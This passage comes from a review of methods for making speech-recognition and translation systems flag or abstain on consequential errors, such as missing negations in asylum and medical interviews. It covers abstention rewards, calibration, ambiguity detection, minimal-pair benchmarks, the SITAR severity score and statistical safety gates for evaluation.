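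The filter was also easier to adjust. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. With a filter, an office can change the threshold at any time, so a pharmacist and a border officer could use the same model with different settings.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, came to a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. Training the model to abstain gave inconsistent results. With a separately trained answer checker, they could show 31% of answers to one set of trivia questions, compared with 20% when they used the model's own adjusted confidence. The error rate among the answers shown also fell, from 23% to 14.5%. But when they applied the checker to a second set of questions without retraining it, it scored slightly worse than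 showing no answers at all.

Che and colleagues recommend a related design, in which the model always answers and also reports its confidence, c. Training rewards the report with

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. It isn't enough alone, because a model could earn full marks by writing nonsense and reporting 0%. An honest report of 30% on a hard question earns only 0.79 on average. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers that is worth more than the confidence score.

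With this reward, the small model that had collapsed became more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers used a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they didn't test whether the model could state a reliable confidence score itself.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Telling an existing model that an error could lead to someone being denied asylum would be much cheaper than training one, but the evidence from late 2026 is discouraging, at least for small open models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a scoring rule under which they should abstain when their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

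Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording rather than the threshold.

Moon then trained one model on examples with different thresholds. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, that version answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. A clerk who added a harmless formatting request could therefore make the model less cautious without noticing.

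Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained one model with the penalty written in the prompt. Across the full range of penalties, its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at the two highest thresholds they would have scored better by never answering. An office could test this on its own system by changing the stated penalty for an error and checking whether the number of flags changes.

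### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In the pronoun example, the Spanish doesn't specify who did not know something, so the best response is to ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether language models ask in such cases. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year.

When the researchers asked models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most identified around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers gave them just the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made these requests even rarer.

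Those figures overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also old. Newer evidence suggests that models still tend to go ahead. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a test that pairs each task with a nearly identical one that an AI agent should not carry out. The best of 17 frontier models handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and on average the models did better at acting than at holding back.

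An interpreting system given only a translation prompt is therefore unlikely to ask "Who did not know?" A safer design would use a separate step to check only whether the sentence has more than one reading. To limit false alarms, a program would then stop the translation only if the readings could lead to different decisions. Developers should also test the system with the case file included, since the file might suppress questions as the Wikipedia passages did.

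### Training a system to interrupt

Parashar and colleagues trained their detector to choose when to interrupt a speaker. It estimates how many errors a repetition would correct and weighs that against a penalty for each interruption and each repeated word. A language model then uses the reply to correct only the passage the speaker was asked to repeat.

On recordings of meetings from distant microphones, this method removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the replies and 16% when the replies came from microphones close to the speakers. In both cases it interrupted about five times a minute, which few people would tolerate in an interview. A correction method that never interrupted removed 6%.

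The system needs so many questions partly because it treats every error as equally important. If Parashar and colleagues multiplied the expected errors by the harm each could do, the system would save its questions for words like "not" and "fifteen". The change to the formula would be small, but someone would have to estimate the harm.

Real speakers may also paraphrase, add something new or lose track of what they were saying, and the simulated replies couldn't reproduce that. Parashar and colleagues warn that people with unfamiliar accents might be interrupted more often, but didn't measure this. They also recommend marking corrected passages, because the language model could insert words that nobody said.

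### What a recipe for pivotal words would need

None of these training experiments gave a pivotal word a higher cost than any other word. Developers do have partial versions of most of the other components:

| Component | Closest attempt | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps for wrong and missing words | Huang and colleagues, with Whisper-Tiny | Larger recognisers and real interviews |
| A higher cost for serious errors | Mohamadi and colleagues, with one penalty for all errors | Different costs within one text |
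| Protection against flagging everything | Che and colleagues, on factual questions | Tests on speech and translation |
| A decision to ask | Parashar and colleagues, with simulated replies | Real speakers and estimates of harm |

The largest gap is in labels for the consequences of errors. For medical transcripts, developers could start with the automatic judge that Ellis and colleagues built. The judge needs a correct transcript, which developers already have for their training recordings. Asylum and police work have no equivalent tool, so lawyers and caseworkers would have to label examples.

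A filter that sets its threshold by harm also has to estimate that harm from the likely alternatives to each word, before anyone knows what the speaker said.

Errors on pivotal words are also rare. If 1% of words are pivotal and a recogniser gets 5% of those wrong, a developer needs 20 million words, or more than 2,000 hours of speech, to collect 10,000 examples. Adding noise to clean recordings or using synthetic speech can produce errors much faster. Parashar and colleagues trained their detector partly with synthetic voices and lost little accuracy on three of their four collections, but much more on the fourth.

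However, artificial examples can teach the model the wrong lesson. If the noise always covers a "not", the model may learn that noise after "did" means "not". The training set would also need the same noise over harmless words and in sentences with no negation, and many clear recordings of "not" that the model should transcribe without a gap.

A recogniser's ability to leave gaps at the right words would depend on the speakers in its training data. One that makes more errors on Pashto speakers' English would learn to leave more gaps in their testimony. Gaps are better than wrong words, but officials may hold them against the speakers.

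## Testing whether a system flags the right words

A hospital or asylum authority choosing software needs to know whether it flags errors that would change a decision. No published benchmark appears to test this directly. The nearest is the speech translation test by Macháček and colleagues, who write that no established method exists for evaluating confidence and quality estimates in speech translation. They use 329 short segments and score each mark on a wrong word by the severity of the error. They set no limit on the number of marks, and their volunteers judged how far an error would mislead a typical listener, not what an official would decide.

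An authority could build a better test, partly from the minimal pairs, methods for planting errors, and severity score that researchers already have. The other parts are proposals: adding noise to a pivotal word in steps, counting consequential errors when the number of flags is fixed, and trying the flags on caseworkers.

### Building the items

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as a number or a negation. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) uses 119 pairs that differ in a number and 104 in which one sentence has an added negation. The test checks whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the other after processing the signing, so guessing would score 50%. It doesn't check whether the model reports any doubt.

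To test flags, an actor could record "They did not take my brother" and "They did take my brother", leaving a short pause in the second where "not" would be. An engineer would then cover that stretch of both recordings with noise at several levels, from none to enough to hide the word. Listeners who hadn't seen the text would write down what they heard, to show the level at which people can no longer make out the word.

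With no noise, the system should write the right words and flag nothing. When noise hides the one word that differs between the two recordings, they sound the same. A system that writes "They did take my brother" for both without a flag gets one right by luck, so a system should earn credit only if it handles both recordings correctly. At noise levels in between, it can either write the right words or flag the gap.

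The test should also put the same noise over a harmless difference, such as "the house" versus "our house". A system that flags this difference as often as it flags the "not" is detecting noise regardless of how much the word matters.

Speech recognisers can help choose which word pairs to test. *(SimPhon Speech Test)* (2025) describes a hearing test whose developers used speech recognition under simulated hearing loss to find words that people might confuse. An investigator listened to about 140 pairs and kept 58. The developers then ran each word 50 times each with simulated normal hearing and simulated hearing loss, and ranked the pairs by how well the errors distinguished the two conditions. A hospital could use a similar method to find the noise level at which a recogniser starts to transcribe "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine".

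For translation, each step would make the source more ambiguous. "Él dijo que ella no sabía" clearly means "He said that she did not know". Removing "ella" leaves open who did not know, and removing "Él" as well leaves open who said it. A system raises a false alarm if it flags the full sentence, and it has a miss if it translates the shortest version with "he" and doesn't flag that word.

### Planted and natural errors

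Planting errors in finished text takes less work. For *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) took English sentences from British government guidance and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They used only text published between August 2024 and August 2025, to reduce overlap with the models' training data. DeepL translated the sentences into German, and GPT-4o added one error each to half of the translations. The results then went through three rounds of automatic checks and a manual check. The test set has 100 errors of each of five kinds: names, numbers, negation or sentiment, safety information, and abusive language.

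Planted errors may be much easier to find than natural ones. When Chopra and colleagues later tested GPT-4o without giving it examples, its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.95 on this collection of planted errors but 0.33 on the 2021 WMT data, which contains natural errors from translation software. GPT-4o had written many of the planted errors, which may have helped it recognise them. That can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R, an older model from a different company, also did much better on the planted errors. The 2021 data also has noisier labels and consists of online comments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting errors.

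Planted errors can be hard to detect. *INVAR-Agri* cites a test in which a strong quality estimation (QE) model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. But as in the QE4PE experiment with professional translators, a model's confidence scores may look different for planted errors than for its own. Adding noise to the audio avoids this problem because the recogniser makes the errors itself.

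The test also needs natural errors from real interviews, recorded with consent, but these take a long time to collect. *InterView-C* contains 342 negations. If a recogniser got 5% of them wrong, the whole collection would yield about 17 errors. Lu and colleagues had so few examples of the most serious errors in real transcripts that they merged the highest severity grades in their scheme.

### Grading errors with SITAR

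The designers of a minimal-pair test know what the changed word would do, but someone has to judge the effect of a natural error. SITAR, a measure that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, could help because it grades errors by whether they change only the wording, the listener's understanding (uptake) or the outcome.

These grades count as 0, 1 and 2, and the worst error largely determines the score. Further errors add less than a third of a point in total. If a transcript has n errors of the same grade, its raw score is

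grade + (1 − 0.68^(n − 1)) / 3

Dividing by 7/3 puts the result between 0 and 1. Seven harmless fillers then score about 0.13, while one error that changes the outcome scores 0.86.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each error three times, and four agents running GPT-5.6 reviewed the results. Lu and colleagues then trained a smaller model on 10,199 pairs of correct and faulty transcripts to predict the score directly. The smaller model runs quickly and always gives the same score for the same input.

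The first validation test of SITAR checked whether its scores improved as Whisper models got larger, and they did on all three collections tested. The second test used 11 faulty versions of each of 30 short passages, made by combining four fixed edits. SITAR ranked the versions in the expected order in 84% of comparisons within a passage. It did best when one version had more outcome-changing errors than the other (91%) and worst when only the number of fillers or repetitions differed (65%).

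Two problems weaken this evidence. Two doctoral students graded the edits, but the scoring rule set the expected order, and nobody ranked the finished transcripts by severity. Lu and colleagues also chose the 30 passages from a set of 35 after seeing SITAR's predictions, keeping those that best separated errors of uptake from errors of outcome. They disclose this and say the separation isn't an independent estimate.

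Even on these passages, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.39 to 0.64 for a single error of uptake and from 0.57 to 0.76 for a single error of outcome, so no cut-off separates the two cleanly. In the four passages with a deleted "not", SITAR gave 0.71 when the deletion reversed the choice of flight, but 0.80 when it reversed only whether a colleague was free for lunch.

An authority could use SITAR to decide which natural errors its experts should read first, but not to label errors as consequential. SITAR's training data and tests are in English. It also needs a correct transcript, and its validation doesn't show how it would score a gap marked "[unclear]".

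### Language models as judges of severity

Lu and colleagues trained a separate scorer partly because language models score text inconsistently. They cite research showing that a model's scores can change when someone rewords the instructions, and even when it gets the same instructions twice.

Transcripts were discarded when DeepSeek's grades were too inconsistent or too far from the GPT-5.6 review. This makes the training data cleaner but probably removes many borderline cases, where an authority would most need help. The models did well on clear cases. When the two students agreed on an edit, the model's initial grade matched theirs 107 times out of 108.

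Instructions to the grading model can also distort its ratings. Chopra and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the severity of errors from 1 to 5, and told it to use 2 to 4 for most cases and avoid 1 and 5 unless clearly justified, so the spread of ratings partly reflects that instruction. If the errors involved drug doses, the same instruction could lead the model to rate a lethal error 4 instead of 5.

GPT-4o also judged each sentence on its own. If "the thirtieth of June" replaces "the thirteenth", a model judging the error has no information that an appeal was due on the twentieth unless it is given the case file. Developers used doctors' ratings to refine the instructions for the Gemini-based clinical judge.

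A language model could reasonably sort the errors, with lawyers or clinicians grading every one it labels possibly consequential. They should also grade a random sample of those it labels harmless, since the test would miss any consequential error mislabeled that way. The sorting model should come from a different model family than the system under test, and its version and instructions should stay fixed.

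### What to count

The main measure would be flag recall, the share of consequential errors that the system flags:

flag recall = consequential errors flagged / all consequential errors

A system could score 100% by flagging every word, so the test needs a limit, such as 20 flags per 1,000 words. Testers would set the flagging threshold on separate recordings and keep it fixed during the test.

Bondarenko and colleagues used a similar measure for their Russian lectures, but they counted every kind of error except words the recogniser had left out. They point out that a recogniser could score better on such a measure by leaving out words with low confidence scores. Missing words should therefore count as errors, and a flag at the gap should count as catching the error.

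Which system finds more errors can depend on the share of false flags allowed. On the DiPCo dinner-party recordings, Parashar and colleagues compared entropy with an earlier trained detector. When half of all flags had to be right, the detector found 33.0% of the errors and entropy found 29.0%. When 70% had to be right, the detector found 2.5% and entropy found 11.0%. An authority should set its limit on false flags before it sees any results, based on how much time its staff have to check flags.

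Two further measures would show how much unnecessary checking the flags cause and what they achieve. The first is the number of false alarms, or flags on correct words, per 1,000 words. The second is the number of consequential errors left after a person has acted on the flags, including any that the person introduced. RAS, the score that gives partial credit for gaps, can't replace these measures because it treats every word as equally important.

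Suppose an authority tests two systems on 100,000 words of interviews with a budget of 20 flags per 1,000 words. Reviewers correct 80% of the consequential errors that the system flags, and turn one in 400 correctly transcribed but flagged words into a consequential error. The figures are invented:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | 4% | 6% |
| Consequential errors | 40 | 50 |
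| Consequential errors flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Flag recall | 25% | 80% |
| False alarms per 1,000 words | 8 | 12 |
| Corrected by reviewers | 8 | 32 |
| Introduced by reviewers | 2 | 3 |
| Consequential errors left | 34 | 21 |

System A makes fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms. But most of the errors it flags are harmless, and it leaves 13 additional consequential errors in the files.

Published results show that WER and severity can rank systems differently, though the transcripts tested had no flags. On audiobooks, Lu and colleagues found a WER of 2.9% for the large version of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 and 4.0% for the small Whisper model, but Whisper's transcripts were less distorted as measured by SITAR (0.105 against 0.134).

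### Testing the flags on people

Reviewers won't always correct 80% of flagged errors, so the authority has to measure what they do.

An authority could give caseworkers invented case files in one of three versions, chosen at random: no flags, the system's flags, or the same number of flags on random words. The random flags would show whether any benefit comes from flagging the right words or just from making people read more carefully. Each caseworker would see only one file from any minimal pair. Testers would know what the applicant had said, so they could check the decision as well as the corrected text. They could also ask caseworkers how credible the applicant seemed, to see whether the flags made her seem less credible.

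### How many errors are enough

If a system flags all 300 consequential errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit comes from the same formula used for the error rate among unflagged words. If the system misses one of the 300 errors, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The same limit applies when experts check a language model's grades. If the model grades 10,000 errors as harmless and experts find no wrong grades in a random sample of 300, as many as 100 consequential errors could still be among the rest.

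Collecting 300 natural errors would take a lot of work. System A makes 40 consequential errors in 100,000 words, so finding 300 would require 750,000 words, or about 83 hours of speech. The volunteers who worked with Macháček and colleagues needed about nine minutes to mark each minute of audio once. At that pace, marking the speech would take nearly 800 hours. Checking only for consequential errors may be faster, but most authorities would still need to rely mainly on minimal pairs and use a smaller natural set to check that the results hold for natural errors too.

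The errors also need to come from many speakers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, calculates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded messages, and notes that the result describes variation between messages, not speakers. If m errors come from each speaker and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, n errors are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 errors from each of ten speakers and a correlation of 0.1, 300 errors are worth about 77. A perfect result would then limit the miss rate only to about 4%. Testers should record more people saying fewer sentences each, and resample whole speakers when they calculate the uncertainty.

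### Splitting the results

An overall flag recall of 80% could mean that the system catches 190 of 200 wrong numbers but only 50 of 100 wrong negations. A hospital checking doses might accept that, but an asylum office shouldn't. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for each language, accent and kind of word, including the number of flags each group receives, because a single threshold could use most of the available flags on speakers with unfamiliar accents.

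Some kinds of error can also cluster in particular accents. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports that damaged names and badly garbled questions often occur together in Nigerian speech. Reporting results separately by accent and by kind of word could hide a problem with names spoken in one accent.

That study sorts errors automatically, but testers should check the categories by hand because its rules can misclassify words. Numbers count only when written in digits, so "fifteen" is missed. Every inserted word counts as a content word, even an invented "not". Capitalised words count as names, which would include the "They" at the start of the applicant's sentence.

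Each group needs enough errors to give a reliable estimate of its miss rate. Peng and colleagues found that their detector for missing words had almost no recall on two collections, which they attributed to the collections containing almost no missing words. If an authority divides 300 errors evenly among five languages and six kinds of word, each combination of language and kind of word gets ten. Even if the system misses none of the ten, its true miss rate for that group could be as high as 26%.

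### Safety gates

An authority could still average the results across those groups and approve a system that fails one of them. To prevent this, Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes "non-compensatory safety gates", each of which a system has to pass no matter how well it does elsewhere.

Before testing, a health service would state what the system is for and have clinicians decide which failures are critical. It would then gather evidence on whether the system recognises clinically important speech, preserves meaning, suits local care, and passes dangerous cases to a person. It would also check whether patients understand the spoken answer and can act on it, and who is responsible for the system. If a Somali-speaking patient reported a warning sign after surgery and the system missed it, for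 example, that failure could block the system's use even if its average performance was good.

Hussein sets no universal numerical thresholds and calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal, not a validated standard". Researchers still need to test whether the framework is practical, where to set its gates, and whether the gates improve patients' health.

A strict gate tested on too few errors will often reject a good system. Suppose a gate requires 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of wrong drug names in Somali. A system could pass by missing none of 59 errors, but one with a true miss rate of 1% would have only a 55% chance of doing so. With five such gates, its chance of passing them all would be about 5%. Testing 181 errors per gate and allowing up to four misses gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing all five to about 83%.

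Current detectors would probably fail such a gate. Parashar and colleagues' detector found at most 80% of the errors in any of their four collections, even when half of its flags were allowed to be wrong. An authority could set a lower gate where staff can check the whole recording, and keep using interpreters for the languages and tasks in which the system fails.
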